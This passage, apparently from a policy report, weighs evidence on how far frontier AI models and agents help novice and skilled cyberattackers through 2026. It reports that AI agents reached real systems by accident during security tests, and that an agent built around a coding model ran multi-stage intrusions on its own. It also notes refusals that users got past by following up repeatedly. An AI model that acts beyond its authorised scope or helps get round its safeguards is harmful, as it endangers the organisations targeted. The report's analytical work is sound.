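The best evidence about newcomers is a randomised trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people practice systems to attack and let half of them use leading AI models, as they report in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, commissioned the work from RAND to learn how much AI helps people below expert level.

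Participants attempted three complete attacks, each a series of tasks. Nearly all failed the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five points among people with a technical background. The researchers described most differences in completion as statistically insignificant.

The size of the trial explains part of this. Even if half of the 157 people had been novices, each group would have had only about 40 of them, and the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been roughly 20 percentage points either way. The trial is therefore compatible with either no benefit to novices or a large one. It provides even less evidence about the harder attacks, because when almost everybody fails, only a very large effect can be detected.

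Most of the novices' gain came on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave the novices some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than it helped them at every step. Beginners in Mehta and colleagues' deepfake trial also did much better once somebody told them which tools to use and how.

Among participants who finished an attack, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it, though neither difference was statistically significant. Safeguards slowed some people down. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

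*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one student with no hacking experience who used an AI agent on competition exercises. This case can illustrate how such tools help, but it can't show how many beginners would succeed.

A three-day hacking contest compared far more people, with 120 teams using AI agents and 958 competing without them, but two accounts of it reached opposite conclusions about who gained. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of the AI teams solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46% of the others. AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the other teams overall but only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%, which suggests that AI helped weaker teams most. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports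 that experienced teams made sizeable gains and less-skilled ones did worse.

The accounts may conflict partly because they define skill differently. Ranking teams by their results measures something different from sorting them by experience beforehand, and the lower ranks of an open contest include many teams that hardly tried. The teams also chose whether to use AI, and those that did may have been more motivated or better prepared. So the contest can't show whether AI helps novices or experts more.

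### The same attacks without the beginners

In the RAND trial, people worked for up to eight hours with the chatbots of August 2025 and almost always failed the harder attacks. By April 2026 these results were out of date. Sperisen and colleagues gave the trial's practice attacks to Anthropic's coding agent, which completed each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it plain instructions that required no knowledge of hacking, and had to step in only when a process got stuck.

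The models in the retest were newer than those in the trial, and they acted on their own instead of advising a person. The comparison can't show which change mattered more. If autonomy mattered more, the weak point in 2025 was the beginner who had to carry out the advice. Novices similarly limited what models achieved in the biology tasks studied by Zhang and colleagues.

No novices took part in the retest, so the claim in its title is an inference. It is a reasonable one, since the user only had to install the agent and tell it what to do. The low times and costs are less certain, because one model saved time and money by using progress another had already made on the same target.

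The larger limitation is that nobody was defending the practice systems. The result shows that an unskilled person can probably get into a neglected system, but not what would happen at a company with an alert security team. Sperisen and colleagues accept that AI may also help defenders, and they call for tests in which skilled people try to detect and stop the agent.

### What one developer saw

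AI developers can observe some real attackers because they see what people ask their models to do. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds (560) had used Anthropic's models to develop malicious software.

The researchers scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Users' technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28. More people with low or moderate skill were using the models during live attacks, not just to prepare for them. Guru and colleagues concluded that attackers were moving towards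 riskier activities without having to become more skilled.

This is the most direct sign that AI is doing skilled work for unskilled people, but it depends on how well the company could judge their skill. An expert who leaves everything to the model may look like a beginner. And the score measures how worrying an account is, not whether an attack succeeded, so someone could score highly without any known victim.

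The company studied only banned accounts with enough detail to classify, and it accepts that better detection may explain some of the increase. Its records also don't show what these people could do before they used AI, and some may have been running rented kits for years.

Most of the 832 still used AI mainly to prepare. Only 54 used it to move further into a network after breaking in, and those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

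### The rise of autumn 2026

For most of 2026, officials expected more attacks than they saw. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November he wrote that attacks had still not risen in line with the number of newly found flaws.

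Three weeks later the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The statements are compatible if victims' reports took weeks to arrive, or if the rise was clear but smaller than the surge in newly found flaws.

The NCSC described attackers using agent software that security professionals had built to test their clients' defences. They combined it with cheap open-weight models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. The software was faster and more thorough than people working without such tools, and it was cheap to run at scale. But it was easy to detect, and none of the weaknesses it exploited were new. The agency thought organisations could have prevented nearly everything it had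 seen by following established security practice.

It also said that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. Typical attackers already have some skill or kits, so the tools could still have helped people with neither a lot. The same post called the effect "an uplift in capability", which in context seems to mean speed, persistence and scale. That description fits skilled attackers doing more at least as well as it fits newcomers.

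Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to *Double Trouble* (2026). The table uses further figures from Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). Its April-to-August figure is the total to 16 October minus the reports from September and October.

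| Period | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

Businesses filed about five times as many reports per day in October as in September. Reports were already rising before October, so AI agents may not account for the whole increase since 2025. The figures count reports by filing date, and a business may discover a break-in long after it happened. They also leave out financial and telecommunications companies, so the total is too low.

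One attack can lead to several reports if it hits a company that stores data for others. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) suggests such cases have become common. If so, the number of separate attacks rose less than the number of reports.

*Double Trouble* describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, but the regulator's count doesn't separate those from the rest. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* describes a different role for AI, arguing that the Japanese language had made the country's companies difficult targets for foreign hackers until AI removed that obstacle. On that account, many of the attackers could already hack and had gone after victims elsewhere before turning to Japan.

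On 5 December, the FBI warned of "largely automated" campaigns against organisations around the world since at least October, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. The FBI gave no number of incidents. It also did not identify the attackers or announce any arrests, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Days earlier, another American agency, which protects civilian government networks, had said that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

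These accounts are good evidence that attacks increased and that AI played some part, but they can't show who the attackers were or whether they had lacked the skill before. The little that is known about the attackers suggests that some were experienced. The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-backed hackers were using one of the agent programs. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that most of Britain's nationally significant incidents that spring came from hostile foreign governments, which had skilled hackers long before AI.

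The attacks' noisiness is also ambiguous evidence of skill, because a beginner might not know how to hide and an expert running a cheap tool against thousands of targets might not bother to. Investigators could learn more by checking the previous records of people they arrest, as with fraud, and whether the number of separate attackers has grown or only the number of attacks.

Officials have sometimes blamed skilled users of AI rather than beginners. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*, the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, attributed the growing danger to AI use by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". He was warning about finding flaws at scale, which is harder than exploiting old ones left unpatched.

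### Agents that do the work themselves

Agents have only recently become able to work alone. In February 2024, DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* found no evidence that language models could yet complete several phases of an attack without human help. In 2026, AISI reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing attacks.

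On 1 December 2026, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned organisations to reconsider their risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had just solved AISI's hardest cyber range, which had no deliberately planted flaws.

Real attackers had begun using agents this way by late 2025. Guru and colleagues describe an espionage campaign in which someone built software around Anthropic's coding agent that let it carry out many stages of an attack and make decisions on its own. The attackers broke into government and infrastructure systems in several countries. Building that software took skill, so the agents at first helped capable people do much more.

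Other people soon built similar abilities into a product. ThreatRoundup (2026) reports that a free agent program for authorised security testing came out in July 2026 and that attackers abused it within weeks. This resembles the step from the first Reddit face swaps to FakeApp. The program's download page disappeared on 8 October, but of the 8,427 installations that a survey found exposed to the internet by late November, 7,596 first appeared after the page disappeared. Some belonged to researchers and professional testers, but losing the original source did not stop people from using the program, just as abuse continued on other sites after MrDeepFakes closed.

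Restrictions on the underlying models also help only for a limited time. The Decoder reports that AISI found open-weight models match the cyber performance of the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI sees those months as a chance for defenders to use the stronger models first.

Nothing in the early deepfake record closely resembles these agents. A person using FakeApp had to choose a victim, collect the pictures and start the program, and the program could not detect a bad result and try another approach. In 2020, Bateman imagined blackmailers automating more of the work, but he thought a major shift to deepfakes was unlikely.

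FakeApp improved only one step in the chain, while an agent can carry out several in a row, adjust when one fails and repeat the process against the next target unattended. The user's own knowledge then matters less than access to a capable model, the money to run it and the willingness to attack. According to ThreatRoundup, people still picked the targets and supervised the agents in the campaigns the FBI described. Someone also still has to collect and launder a ransom after an agent steals a company's files.

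Agents can also get into systems by accident. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026, mostly using basic methods. The early face-swapping programs, by contrast, could harm someone only after a person had decided to make a fake of them.
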